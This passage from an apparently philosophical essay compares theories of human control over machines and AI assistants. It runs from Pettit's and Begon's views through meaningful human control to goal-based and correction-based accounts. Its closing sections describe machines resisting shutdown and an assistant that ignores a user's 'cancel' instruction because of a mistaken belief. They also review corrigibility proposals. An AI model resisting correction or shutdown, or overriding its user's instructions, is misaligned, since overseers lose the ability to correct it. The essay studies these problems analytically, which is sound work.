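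Begon defends the capability approach differently, agreeing with Cohen that freedom requires control. Living in a region without malaria is therefore not a capability, though a government may promote it as a means to one, such as being able to stay healthy. Begon thinks Cohen mistakenly reads the approach as an account of what makes a life go well, when it can instead be an account of what governments should secure for people. Passive benefits improve lives, but a government should not impose them without consulting the people concerned, because that treats them as unfit to decide for themselves. A woman may choose sterilisation and so give up the option of having children, but a state that forces it on her insults her as well as taking away something she may value. When a measure affects everyone at once, as eliminating malaria does, no individual can control it without taking control from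 the others, so Begon would have the group decide democratically.

However, a person can have control in Begon's sense without steering. Following Pettit, Begon accepts that an unconscious patient is free with regard to her treatment if the doctors give her what she prefers because she prefers it. But Begon also requires people to arrive at their choices without coercion, with knowledge of the relevant facts, and after careful thought. Pettit's conditions concern only what happens once the preference exists, so the robot in the last row of the table would still meet all of them if somebody had hypnotised the care-home resident into liking tea.

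### When the person has never considered the matter

It is a lot to expect a person to think carefully about questions that have never occurred to her. Pettit assumes that what someone would have chosen reflects a disposition she actually has, since otherwise acting on it would give her no power. This assumption is often safe. A lifelong vegetarian who has never heard of haggis would refuse it if she knew what was in it, so a robot that kept it off her plate would be following her preference.

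The traveller's weekend in May is less straightforward, because she had not thought about it. She might have said yes if a friend had suggested the trip on a sunny morning and no if the idea had come up after a long day at work. The wording of a question can also change the answer. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble that might save everyone. A second group saw the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22 per cent of them preferred the certain outcome, which now read as 400 people dying. If the two groups were alike, at least about half of the people would have answered differently had they been in the other group. For them, the question of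 what they would have chosen has no answer until someone decides how to word it.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe such gaps. According to David Lewis, "the traveller would have said yes" is true only if she says yes in all the imagined situations that most resemble the real one. If she says yes in some of them and no in others, "she would have said yes" and "she would have said no" are both false. Robert Stalnaker held that in such a case the two statements are neither true nor false. On both theories, the assistant has no preference to follow, so the assistant itself decides to book the trip. The traveller's delight on finding the ticket does not change this, because a weekend at home might have delighted her just as much.

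In an article on consent that people would have given if asked, the philosopher David Enoch begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion and distinguishes two concerns, both called autonomy. Non-alienation is about whether what happens to a person fits with what she deeply cares about, and sovereignty is about whether she has the say. A trip to see her sister may fit the traveller's life very well, so an assistant that knows her can avoid alienating her even where she has no definite preference. But it can't give her sovereignty that way, and sovereignty is closer to what "decisive" means.

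People who have no view on a question often have a view on who should answer it. Pettit's account can include this, since it covers preferences about when to give way to what others want. The traveller may never have thought about May and yet be sure that nobody should spend her money without asking. If so, the assistant went against her preference when it bought the ticket, even if she likes the trip. If she would rather leave such things to the assistant, and can take the job back if she stops liking the results, then she has virtual control over the arrangement, even though the choice of weekend did not depend on any preference of hers.

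## The view that a machine is controlled when it follows human reasons

Santoni de Sio, van den Hoven and other philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology approach control through moral responsibility. They ask whether a machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons, and whether somebody understands the machine well enough to answer for it. Their theory adapts philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of when people are responsible for their own actions.

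### Two kinds of control over a car

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, describes a driver who turns his car to the right. Ordinarily the driver could have turned left instead, and Fischer says he then has two kinds of control. He has guidance control because he actually steers the car to the right, and regulative control because he has the power to steer it somewhere else.

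Now suppose that the steering has a hidden fault. If the driver tried to go any other way, the car would veer to the right exactly as it does now. He never tries, so the fault makes no difference. In another version, the car has dual controls, and a driving instructor would have steered it to the right if the driver had shown any inclination to go elsewhere. In both versions, the driver has guidance control without regulative control. Fischer writes, "I control the car, but I do not have control over the car."

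Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control. Like Frankfurt in his 1969 paper, they think a person can be responsible for what he does even if he could not have done otherwise. Guidance control is therefore weaker than the control Pettit describes. The driver with faulty steering fails Pettit's test because he would not have gone left if he had preferred to.

One of the two conditions for guidance control is that the mechanism behind the action, such as ordinary deliberation, responds to reasons. To test this, we keep the mechanism the same and imagine different reasons. Fischer calls a mechanism strongly responsive if the person would act differently whenever she had sufficient reason to, and weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which she would. Responsibility requires something in between. The person must recognise reasons in a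 coherent pattern, and at least some of them must be able to move her to act. Someone who stays up watching television when she knows she should sleep can meet this standard if she sees which reasons matter and would get up for a fire alarm. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the contrasting example of an agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to go outside and help somebody, but whose phobia keeps him indoors.

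The other condition is that the mechanism is the agent's own. She makes it hers by taking responsibility for it, which means believing, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for them. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, is still responsible for the decision. Brainwashing fails this condition because somebody else implanted the victim's new way of deciding, even if it responds to reasons.

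### From people to machines

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand by campaigners that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain responsible for them. The phrase won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant, and Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that it still has no universally accepted definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough to meet the demand. The person may be able to influence only some parts of the process, and not those that matter most morally. She may lack information or options, like an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. Or she may be unable to react properly in the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

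Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose instead to treat the machine as part of the mechanism by which people decide and act. They apply Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to the whole system, including the people, the software, and the surroundings.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer win match point and concludes that he is this year's Wimbledon champion. In fact, rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final, but Federer later wins this year's too. The viewer is right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same if he had lost. Similarly, a machine tracks reasons only if it would have behaved differently had the relevant facts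 or people's reasons been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite software that learnt to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A taxi that had learnt to brake for painted crossings and not for the people on them would have the same defect.

How well a system tracks human reasons also depends on where it operates. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still track those reasons well enough on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane.

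Tracking appears to be stricter than the responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza require of people. Fischer compares Nozick's idea to strong responsiveness, which is more than responsibility needs, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a "reasonable threshold" of reliability. The driver of the car with faulty steering, for example, has guidance control. But if the car is part of the mechanism, the mechanism fails to track his reasons, because the car would go right however good his reasons were for going left. That seems the correct result for a machine. The driving-school car is different, because it would respond to the instructor's reasons whatever the learner tried to do.

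Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. The name comes from the way we trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With machines, we may trace responsibility to someone other than the operator. If a pilot cannot avoid a collision because engineers designed the plane's safety system badly, and no reasonable check would have revealed this, the engineers may be responsible.

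In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the mechanism must belong to the person whose action it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven change this to require only that somebody understands the system and can answer for it. A taxi can meet that condition because of an engineer the passenger never meets, even if she understands nothing about how it works.

### Loose reins and the scale of reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the tracking condition for cars. They draw from Michon's levels of driving the idea that choosing a destination is enough for control, and they wanted a more demanding condition. They complain that this idea leaves people with "very loose reins", and they point to two dangers. First, the car may do things that don't fit what its user decided, which is unsafe. Second, the idea doesn't distinguish between human and artificial controllers, so software that works the pedals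 counts as a controller just as a person does, though only a person can be responsible for a crash.

Their remedy is for the car to respond to more of people's reasons, which they arrange on a scale by how closely each one bears on what the car does. They start from the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that a single action has many true explanations. A car may turn right because its driver wants to turn right, leave the motorway, go home, have an early night and do well at work. The wish to turn right is a proximal reason, simple and close to the movement itself. Her career is a distal reason, more general and further off. Laws and social norms also guide what people do, and they are further off than any individual's plans. Drivers typically supply the more proximal reasons and governments the more distal ones. The scale shows only the order of the reasons, not how much time passes between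 a reason and the movement. The wish to steer a vehicle on Mars is still the most proximal reason for its turn, even though the vehicle may respond to a command from Earth after a delay of around 14 minutes.

The scale leads to a new diagnosis of the fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The car responded to the driver's proximal reasons, since he could still have braked, but not to his more distal reason, to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry or notice that he was not ready to take over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a better system would have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he failed to react to its warnings. They conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control.

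A defender of the steering view would reject this conclusion. The better car would have given the driver what he wanted, but by taking over when he did nothing, and it is not obvious that this puts him in control. The scale also does not give the taxi passenger any more control. The theory only adds other people whose reasons the car also follows, some of whom understand how it works.

### Whose reasons should the taxi follow?

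According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the people whose reasons a system should track vary from case to case. They suggest that an automated car should always obey the traffic rules set by public authorities and sometimes follow unwritten conventions among road users, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them.

Suppose a passenger who is late for a train asks her taxi to let her out at a bus stop, where the law forbids cars to stop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample policy under which the car ignores any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then responds to the most proximal of the reasons that remain. The passenger's request conflicts with the law, which is a more distal reason, so the taxi drives on. It stops at the next place where stopping is legal, because her request no longer conflicts with a more distal reason.

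A pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi has given it no instruction, but her interest in not being hit counts because laws and norms protect it and the passenger presumably doesn't want to hit anybody. If she has right of way but waves the taxi on, it might wait if it followed only the written rules, but it would go if it also followed convention.

It is harder to decide whether the designer's reasons should count. An engineer who programs the taxi to leave a longer gap on wet roads has a reason that serves everyone nearby. But the company might also want the taxi to pass a shop that pays for the traffic, which is also a human reason and a fairly distal one. The scale cannot exclude this reason, because it orders reasons by their distance from the car's behaviour, not by whether they deserve to count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that which reasons deserve to count is a further moral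 question, on which reasonable people may disagree.

Distance is also a poor guide to a reason's importance. If the passenger plans to be at work by nine but feels sick and wants to get out, her plan is more distal than her wish to stop. Taken literally, the two rules would keep her in the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the rules only as an illustration, and say that other policies could put some proximal reasons first. But a policy that always put proximal reasons first would let John drive past the scene of an accident, as he wanted to.

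John's car stops against his wishes because it gives priority to his duty to help. In a companion story, Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog when her car swerves round a wreck she hasn't seen. Her car overrides her driving to serve her more general plan of getting home safely. John's car overrides his general plan as well, for the sake of the crash victims.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a society or a state can be among the controllers of a system, so they can say that John's car is under meaningful human control even while he pulls uselessly at the wheel. But John has no control over whether it stops. He is like the learner in the driving-school car, and the law is like the instructor. A passenger who never wanted to do anything illegal might not notice this, just as a learner who only turned right would not discover what the instructor was ready to do.

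Whether society controls the car depends on what would happen if society changed its mind. If parliament abolished the duty to stop and the manufacturer promptly updated the software, the car would be tracking society's reasons. If the old rule stayed in the software for years, the car would be following a reason society no longer had. To turn the law into code, the manufacturer also has to decide what counts as an accident and how long the car should wait at one. The manufacturer probably has more control over such details than parliament does.

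It may still be right for the car to stop, and the late passenger may still be in control of her journey. A human taxi driver might also refuse to stop at the bus stop. The passenger controls where she is going, within limits that other people set on what the taxi may do on the way.

### Good reasons and actual motives

"The passenger's reason" can mean what moves her to act (a motivating reason) or what actually counts in favour of an action (a normative reason). In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) describes Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason.

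The Delft theorists usually describe reasons as intentions and plans, which are close to motives. Veluwenkamp argues that a machine should track normative reasons instead, because the theory's appeal comes from accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's. A drug addict acts on a motive, her craving, every time she takes the drug, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop.

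A car that tracked only good reasons might have to disobey its passengers for their own good. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. But it seems sensible for a car to refuse if its passenger tells it to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge.

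Kozlovski considers separating the two cases with a proposal by Siebert and colleagues that designers set explicit moral limits on a system. They could forbid the car to leave the road except in an emergency, and also bar it from judging the passenger's choice of destination, so the gambler would get to the casino. In effect, the passenger's preference would be decisive, in Pettit's sense, for destinations, and the car would still track good reasons in everything else.

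Veluwenkamp's other objection is that tracking may not reveal who is responsible for a machine. Supporters of the theory hope to identify that person by finding out whose reasons the machine tracks, which works only if reasons belong to particular people. If a man has a reason to visit a woman because she is his mother, a stranger doesn't share that reason. If the reason is that the visit would create happiness, anyone who could create as much happiness by visiting her has the same reason. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are like this. If they are right, the operator's reasons are also the designer's, and tracking cannot show which of them is responsible.

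Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters could deny that all reasons are shared in this way, but that would conflict with many ethical theories. They could go back to motives, which do belong to individuals, but would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which Veluwenkamp finds most plausible.

Under that option, tracking would require only that a machine do what there is good reason to do, and Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem. A machine could meet this requirement without being under any particular person's direction, so tracking alone would no longer connect the machine to a controller.

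It also fits badly with one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, in which a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They hold that the weapon tracks the relevant reasons because it responds to the commander's. They are surely right about control, since people can control machines for bad aims. But the commander's reasons are his motives for the attack, not good reasons for it.

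### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main argument is that even a complete list of good reasons often fails to show what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and it usually would not. A taxi passenger may face the same kind of choice when she has good reasons to take the quick motorway and different good reasons to take the pretty coast road.

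Kozlovski objects that the scale of proximal and distal reasons can't settle such choices, because it would have to give each reason a number and there is no common unit for measuring them. This is not quite fair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the order of reasons matters and use it to show how close each reason is to the action, not how much weight it has. But the scale still doesn't settle the taxi's choice, because the beauty of one road and the speed of the other may be equally close to what the car does, and the two rules don't break such a tie.

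The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in such cases a person can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it. She thinks that people shape their own lives in these moments. If so, a taxi that silently picks the motorway takes over the passenger's choice. Tracking does not reveal this loss, because either road fits her reasons. Pettit's test does, because it checks whether the taxi would have taken the coast road if she had preferred it.

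A defender of the theory could reply that the passenger's choice is itself a reason. Once she says "the coast", her reasons favour that route, and a car that tracks reasons will take it. This reply seems good, but it means the car sometimes has to ask her, because no amount of information about her other reasons would reveal a choice she hasn't made. Some theorists think AI systems should make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski points out that this could severely limit the systems' usefulness if such cases are common.

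Tracing has the same problem. Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and cites the first patient's age. Other factors favour the second patient, and the reasons as a whole favour neither. A doctor who follows the recommendation can say what the system took into account, but she can't justify the choice unless she also knows what trade-offs its designers built in.

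### Why somebody has to understand the machine

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a machine that tracks reasons without meeting the tracing condition to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour is "responsive to someone's reasons, but not to the agent's reasons". The comparison is a little strained, since a machine might respond well to its user's own reasons even if nobody understood how.

A more practical argument is that somebody must be able to tell when the tracking is about to fail. The wolf software gave correct answers on the photographs it received, and only a person who knew that it relied on snow could have predicted its mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the main purpose of tracing is to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent an accident, rather than to find someone to blame after one.

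This is why they want the same person to both understand the machine and be responsible for it. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. The weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it and the two groups together have all the necessary knowledge.

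Understanding a machine clearly helps a person to control it, but it is less clear that accepting responsibility for it does. A pilot who knows her aircraft and flies it well is in control of it even if she would refuse all blame for a crash. An engineer who understands a car thoroughly and accepts responsibility for whatever it does is still not in control of it after it has been sold if she can no longer alter it.

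## The view that control is setting goals and reaching them

An engineer who can no longer alter a car has lost control of it, but a passenger who rides in it to work every morning may have lost nothing that matters to her. Chin and colleagues start with people like the passenger and ask what they can get done.

Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably reaching them, and add that the goals must be plausibly attainable and must not be a foregone conclusion. Travelling faster than light, for example, is not an attainable goal. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states, any of which would do. "At my sister's by Friday night" is a goal of the second kind, since the traveller could take any of several trains. Chin and colleagues leave the required reliability to the context. An engineer might require equipment to work 95 per cent of the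 time, while a traveller might expect to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

### Why not "control over" something?

We usually say that someone controls something. Chin and colleagues avoid this wording because it draws attention to the controller and the thing controlled, and away from how anyone sets the goal or reaches it. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest.

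Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach them a system. An entity can be a person, a company or a country, and a system can include other people. When the United States set out to put a man on the moon, its system included up to 400,000 workers. An entity can control what such a system achieves without directing every part of it. Chin and colleagues apply this to AI as well, and hold that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

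A machine that reliably fulfils wishes can therefore increase a person's control. With the robot arm, a paralysed man can decide to have a drink and then have one. On this view, it matters more that he gets the cup than how much he guides the hand, which would concern a defender of the steering view. Chin and colleagues say that being in control is an active state, but they allow "someone or something" to perform the actions. The machine's actions can then count towards the person's control, whereas Frankfurt would look for the person's own.

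### Four requirements

To be in control, a person must be able to set goals and change them. Chin and colleagues imagine a tourist stuck in heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can take another road, book a later flight, leave the next day or, if the weather at the destination is dangerous, call off the trip. Each change gives up a smaller goal to save a larger one, whereas a tourist who refuses to leave the planned route may lose the whole holiday. Similarly, the traveller whose assistant bought her a train ticket must be able to move the trip if her sister turns out to be away that weekend.

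The definition conflicts with Pettit's account on this point. Chin and colleagues hold that a comatose patient has lost all ability to set goals, so she is not in control of her treatment even if her doctors do exactly what she would have chosen. Pettit would say that her preference is still in control.

The next requirement is a working feedback loop, which Chin and colleagues divide into sensing, decision-making and intervention. The traveller's assistant reads her messages, picks a trip and pays for it, and it can fail at any of these stages. If it relies on last year's messages, it may miss that the sisters have quarrelled. If it pays too late, the cheap fare will be gone. Its decisions can also reinforce themselves. If it counts every train ticket in her inbox as evidence that she likes train trips, each one it buys makes it more likely to buy another.

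The traveller has her own outer loop, in which she checks on the assistant and corrects it. Better information does not always improve that loop. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool for people who supervise several AI coding agents at once. It helped them notice when an agent needed them to step in, but their scores for perceived control (3.94 to 4.31) and successful intervention (3.94 to 4.13) did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Participants said the tool had taken over tracking work that used to reinforce their sense of control.

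The third requirement, requisite variety, comes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, whose law of that name (1956) holds that a system needs enough different responses to counteract whatever disturbs it. The traveller might need a later train if the first is full, a coach if there is a rail strike, or a taxi from the next station if a station is closed. An assistant that can book only trains can deal with the full train but not with the strike or the closed station. Speed also matters, since an assistant that checks for cancellations once a week may find out too late.

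Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, which they call its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. A person is in control only if the system has enough effective variety. If the assistant knows how to book a coach but has a rule against it, the traveller is no better off during a rail strike than if it could book only trains.

Finally, if parts of a system have goals of their own, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the system's goal. Two goals are aligned in this sense if working towards one helps to achieve the other. An assistant that aims for the cheapest fare might choose a train that arrives at two in the morning. But goals that never affect each other need not match. A delivery company has no reason to care whether its driver is learning the guitar. Similarly, the traveller need not care whether her assistant earns a commission, as long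 as the commission doesn't change which ticket it buys.

Two helpers with the same aim can still interfere with each other. Chin and colleagues describe a chef and a kitchen assistant who both salt the food because neither knows the other is doing it. If the traveller's sister had an AI assistant too, each assistant might book a surprise visit for the same weekend, and each sister would arrive to find the other gone.

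### Giving up control to gain it

There is often a trade-off between variety and alignment. The traveller can keep the assistant aligned by making it ask before every purchase, but then it can't buy a cheap fare that appears while she is asleep. Chin and colleagues connect this trade-off with the control paradox, an idea from Di Nucci's (2020) book of the same name.

People often introduce new technology to increase their control of a task, even though they fear that machines will take control away from them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to move a whole flock without directly controlling each sheep at all times. According to a summary of the book on the website The Living Library, Di Nucci sees something similar in politics. Voters hand power to representatives to improve democratic government, but may then feel powerless because they no longer have direct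 control, which could be one cause of populism.

The apparent paradox mostly disappears once we specify what the person controls. The shepherd has less control over the path of each sheep but more over where the flock spends the night. This does not mean that delegating is always worthwhile. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, argue that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, and that the difficulty is working out the limits of delegation. One limit is how much the person can still check. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that handing a routine task to AI frees people for more demanding work but reduces their oversight, and recommends that they review at least a sample of the results.

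Liu and Xu use "control paradox" for the gloomier idea that the technology people add to control AI makes the whole system more complex and so harder to control. For example, if the traveller installed a second assistant to watch the first, she would have to check both.

### Being in control and being well served

A guest on a package tour may enjoy every excursion without having chosen any of them. Under the goal-based definition, she is well served but not in control of those days, because she didn't set the goals.

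That seems right, but only if "set" is read strictly. Chin and colleagues also allow for goals that nobody has put into words and that an observer infers from behaviour. For instance, they say the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although it never explicitly adopted that goal. If merely wanting something counts as setting a goal, then a hungry baby with attentive parents is in control of its meals, and the traveller was in control of a trip she had not yet decided on. To avoid these results, setting a goal has to involve some commitment, as Bratman's intentions do.

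Suppose the traveller had firmly decided to go, but the assistant would have bought the ticket whatever she decided, because its makers gave it the fixed aim of keeping families in touch. Chin and colleagues distinguish control of a particular goal from control in general. A person is in control of a particular goal if she has some system available that would reliably achieve it. The traveller appears to pass this test for visiting her sister, but she would fail it for staying at home.

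The clause about foregone conclusions may exclude the traveller after all. Chin and colleagues do not count a goal that is reliably achieved through inaction, and she would have got her ticket whatever she did. The assistant did act, but a system is something a person deploys to reach her goals, and she can hardly be deploying an assistant that would ignore a different decision. On this reading, the clause is much like Pettit's condition that a person's preference must decide the outcome whichever option she prefers.

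In their formal statement of control in general, Chin and colleagues say that an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and uses only systems that can reliably achieve them. Taken literally, this would let people gain control by wanting less. A prisoner whose only remaining goal was to read the books in the prison library would count as fully in control, although Berlin and Pettit denied that a man can free himself by coming to like his cell.

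Chin and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they add that someone in control can set goals freely. They also say AI can benefit people by widening the range of goals they can pursue. The definition would be better if it included that range, so that a person has more control the more goals she could set and reach.

A machine might also serve its user faithfully even though it could do otherwise. Suppose the assistant's maker could switch it overnight to favour hotels that pay for customers, but has never done so. The definition of control does not require such a switch to be impossible. In one example, a delivery driver steals his lorry and its load, and the company loses control of the delivery. If the possibility of theft were enough to remove control, no company with employees would ever have it. Chin and colleagues accept that nobody has absolute control.

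But "reliably" can mean that something has a good record, or that it would keep succeeding across a range of circumstances. *A new control problem?* (Nyholm 2022) calls the second property robustness. A skilled driver stays in control of a car in bad weather and when tired, while a less skilled one may manage only in good conditions. If the assistant serves the traveller only while her interests happen to suit its maker, it may have a perfect record but is not robust. Even a robust assistant would fail Pettit's stricter condition if its service still depended on the maker's favour.

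### Is more control always better?

Nyholm lists five aspects of control, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- whether the thing fits or tracks her values, wishes or instructions
- how well she understands it
- whether she can monitor it
- how precisely and how often she can intervene
- whether she can change or stop it

When the assistant bought the ticket, the traveller had the first of these aspects of control and perhaps none of the others. This suggests she had a little control, whereas a defender of steering would say she had none. Different people can also have different aspects of control. The assistant's engineers may understand the assistant and be able to change it without knowing that the traveller has a sister.

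Nyholm doubts that more control is always better, citing an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A passenger on a motorway tells her self-driving car to stop, and it obeys at once and causes a crash. A defender of the goal-based view could reply that she had too little control, because stopping met a small goal at the expense of her larger goal of arriving alive. This is a good reply if she spoke without thinking. But if she did want to stop in the fast lane, the car gave her the control she asked for, and that control was bad for everyone behind her. This is consistent with the definition, since Chin and colleagues say that control implies nothing about whether a goal is good.

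Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who controls whom or what. Self-control is good, perhaps in itself, while controlling another adult is usually bad in itself. If an AI system pursues a person's own goals, we might see it as an extension of her agency, and her control over it as a kind of self-control. But a robot that looks and behaves like a human being can represent a person, and wanting complete control over it is then ethically problematic, even if it has no mind. Yet having no control over it might be unsafe.

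According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replies that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. We already accept this kind of control between people. A head chef can tell a cook what to prepare, but not how to vote. The reply also fits the goal-based view, which holds that nobody needs complete control of a machine. The traveller would gain nothing by approving every box the assistant fills in on the railway's website.

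### Driving and governing

In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people.

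Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

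On the day the report appeared, Amodei responded that people should not surrender their free will to AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing over governance. His view of letting AI carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is more mixed, and he thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its story. She also finds Amodei's position similar to that of OpenAI head Sam Altman, who had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

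The goal-based definition helps explain why an argument about cars does not settle a question about government. A passenger who lets the car drive still decides where to go, and if the car drives better than she does, she gets there more reliably, so her control increases. An AI system that governed a country would choose the country's goals as well as how to reach them. Its citizens might be healthier and richer, but like the guest on the package tour, they would not have chosen those goals themselves.

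In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He suggested that the distribution could be "derived from human values". This case is harder to classify because the results might then match what people care about, but people's control would depend on whether they could change the rules.

No sharp line separates performing a task from governing. Chin and colleagues observe that the level of a goal depends on whose point of view we take. Hiring one driver is a routine operation for a delivery company, but taking the job may be a strategic decision for the driver. Similarly, an AI system that times a city's traffic lights performs a task for the council. If it shortens the average journey by sending lorries down a quiet street, it also makes a decision that matters a great deal to the street's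 residents.

Amodei's own exceptions don't follow the distinction either. Castro reports that Amodei would consider slowing or stopping automation where it threatens severe disruption to jobs, or where AI helps develop the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. Developing AI is a task, much of it writing software, but whoever does it also influences which goals later machines will pursue.

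## The view that control is the power to correct and stop

People who worry about losing control of AI often mean losing the ability to correct or stop it, which is a narrower concern than failing to reach their goals. According to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), control is lost when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The corresponding view is that a person controls a machine as long as she can correct and stop it, however much it does by itself.

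### What if she changed her mind?

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) test whether someone is in control of a machine by asking whether it would still obey if she changed her mind. They take the test from the AI researcher Alex Turner, who called the property non-obstruction.

Suppose the traveller finds the confirmation, decides she would rather stay home that weekend, and tells her assistant to cancel. The assistant passes the test if it cancels, even though it never asked her before buying. It fails if it would keep the booking because it confidently predicts that she will enjoy seeing her sister, even if she is delighted with the trip and never tries to cancel.

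The formal test covers a range of changes in what a person wants and the resulting changes in her behaviour. A machine is non-obstructive if, after each change, she would do at least as well with it running as she would if it shut down. This is a weaker condition than Pettit's decisive preference, under which a person gets whichever option she prefers. A taxi that serves only the city centre does not obstruct a passenger who decides to go to the airport, as long as it lets her out.

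### Corrigibility and the off switch

A machine with a long-term goal usually has a reason to keep running, whatever the goal is. An assistant whose goal is to arrange as many pleasant weekends as possible can't arrange any once someone switches it off. It may therefore resist being switched off even if it has no wish to survive for its own sake.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called a machine "corrigible" if it does not resist correction. As Carey and Everitt recount, a corrigible machine at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the machine tends to repair it or at least report the fault. When the machine modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

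One early proposal, utility indifference, compensates the machine for being switched off, so that it gains nothing by preventing a shutdown or by provoking one. But such a machine may have no reason to keep the shutdown button working, or to avoid building other systems that resist correction.

Another proposal has the machine serve a person's preferences without being told what they are, so it has to learn them from what she does. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied such a machine in a model called the off-switch game. When the person reaches for the switch, the machine has evidence that it is about to do something she doesn't want. The researchers proved that the machine has an incentive to follow her instructions if those instructions are optimal.

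Later work found that the machine may ignore people's instructions because they are often not optimal, or because it started with mistaken beliefs about what people want. An assistant that is practically certain everyone enjoys visiting their family might treat a user's instruction to "cancel the trip" as a slip. The instruction can't correct the assistant's mistaken belief, because that belief leads the assistant to discount it.

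More recent work tries to build acceptance of correction into the machine's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives a machine no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goal. Its method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the machine had rejected all updates. The machine then gains nothing by blocking an update, since the score already assumes that no update takes effect. In tests on navigation puzzles and on language models that write code, the systems accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when nobody intervened. Potham and Harms (2025) go further, proposing that a machine's only goal should be to empower a particular person to guide and correct it.

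### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt wanted a definition precise enough to prove things about. They consider a single instruction, to shut down, and model the situation as a chain of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

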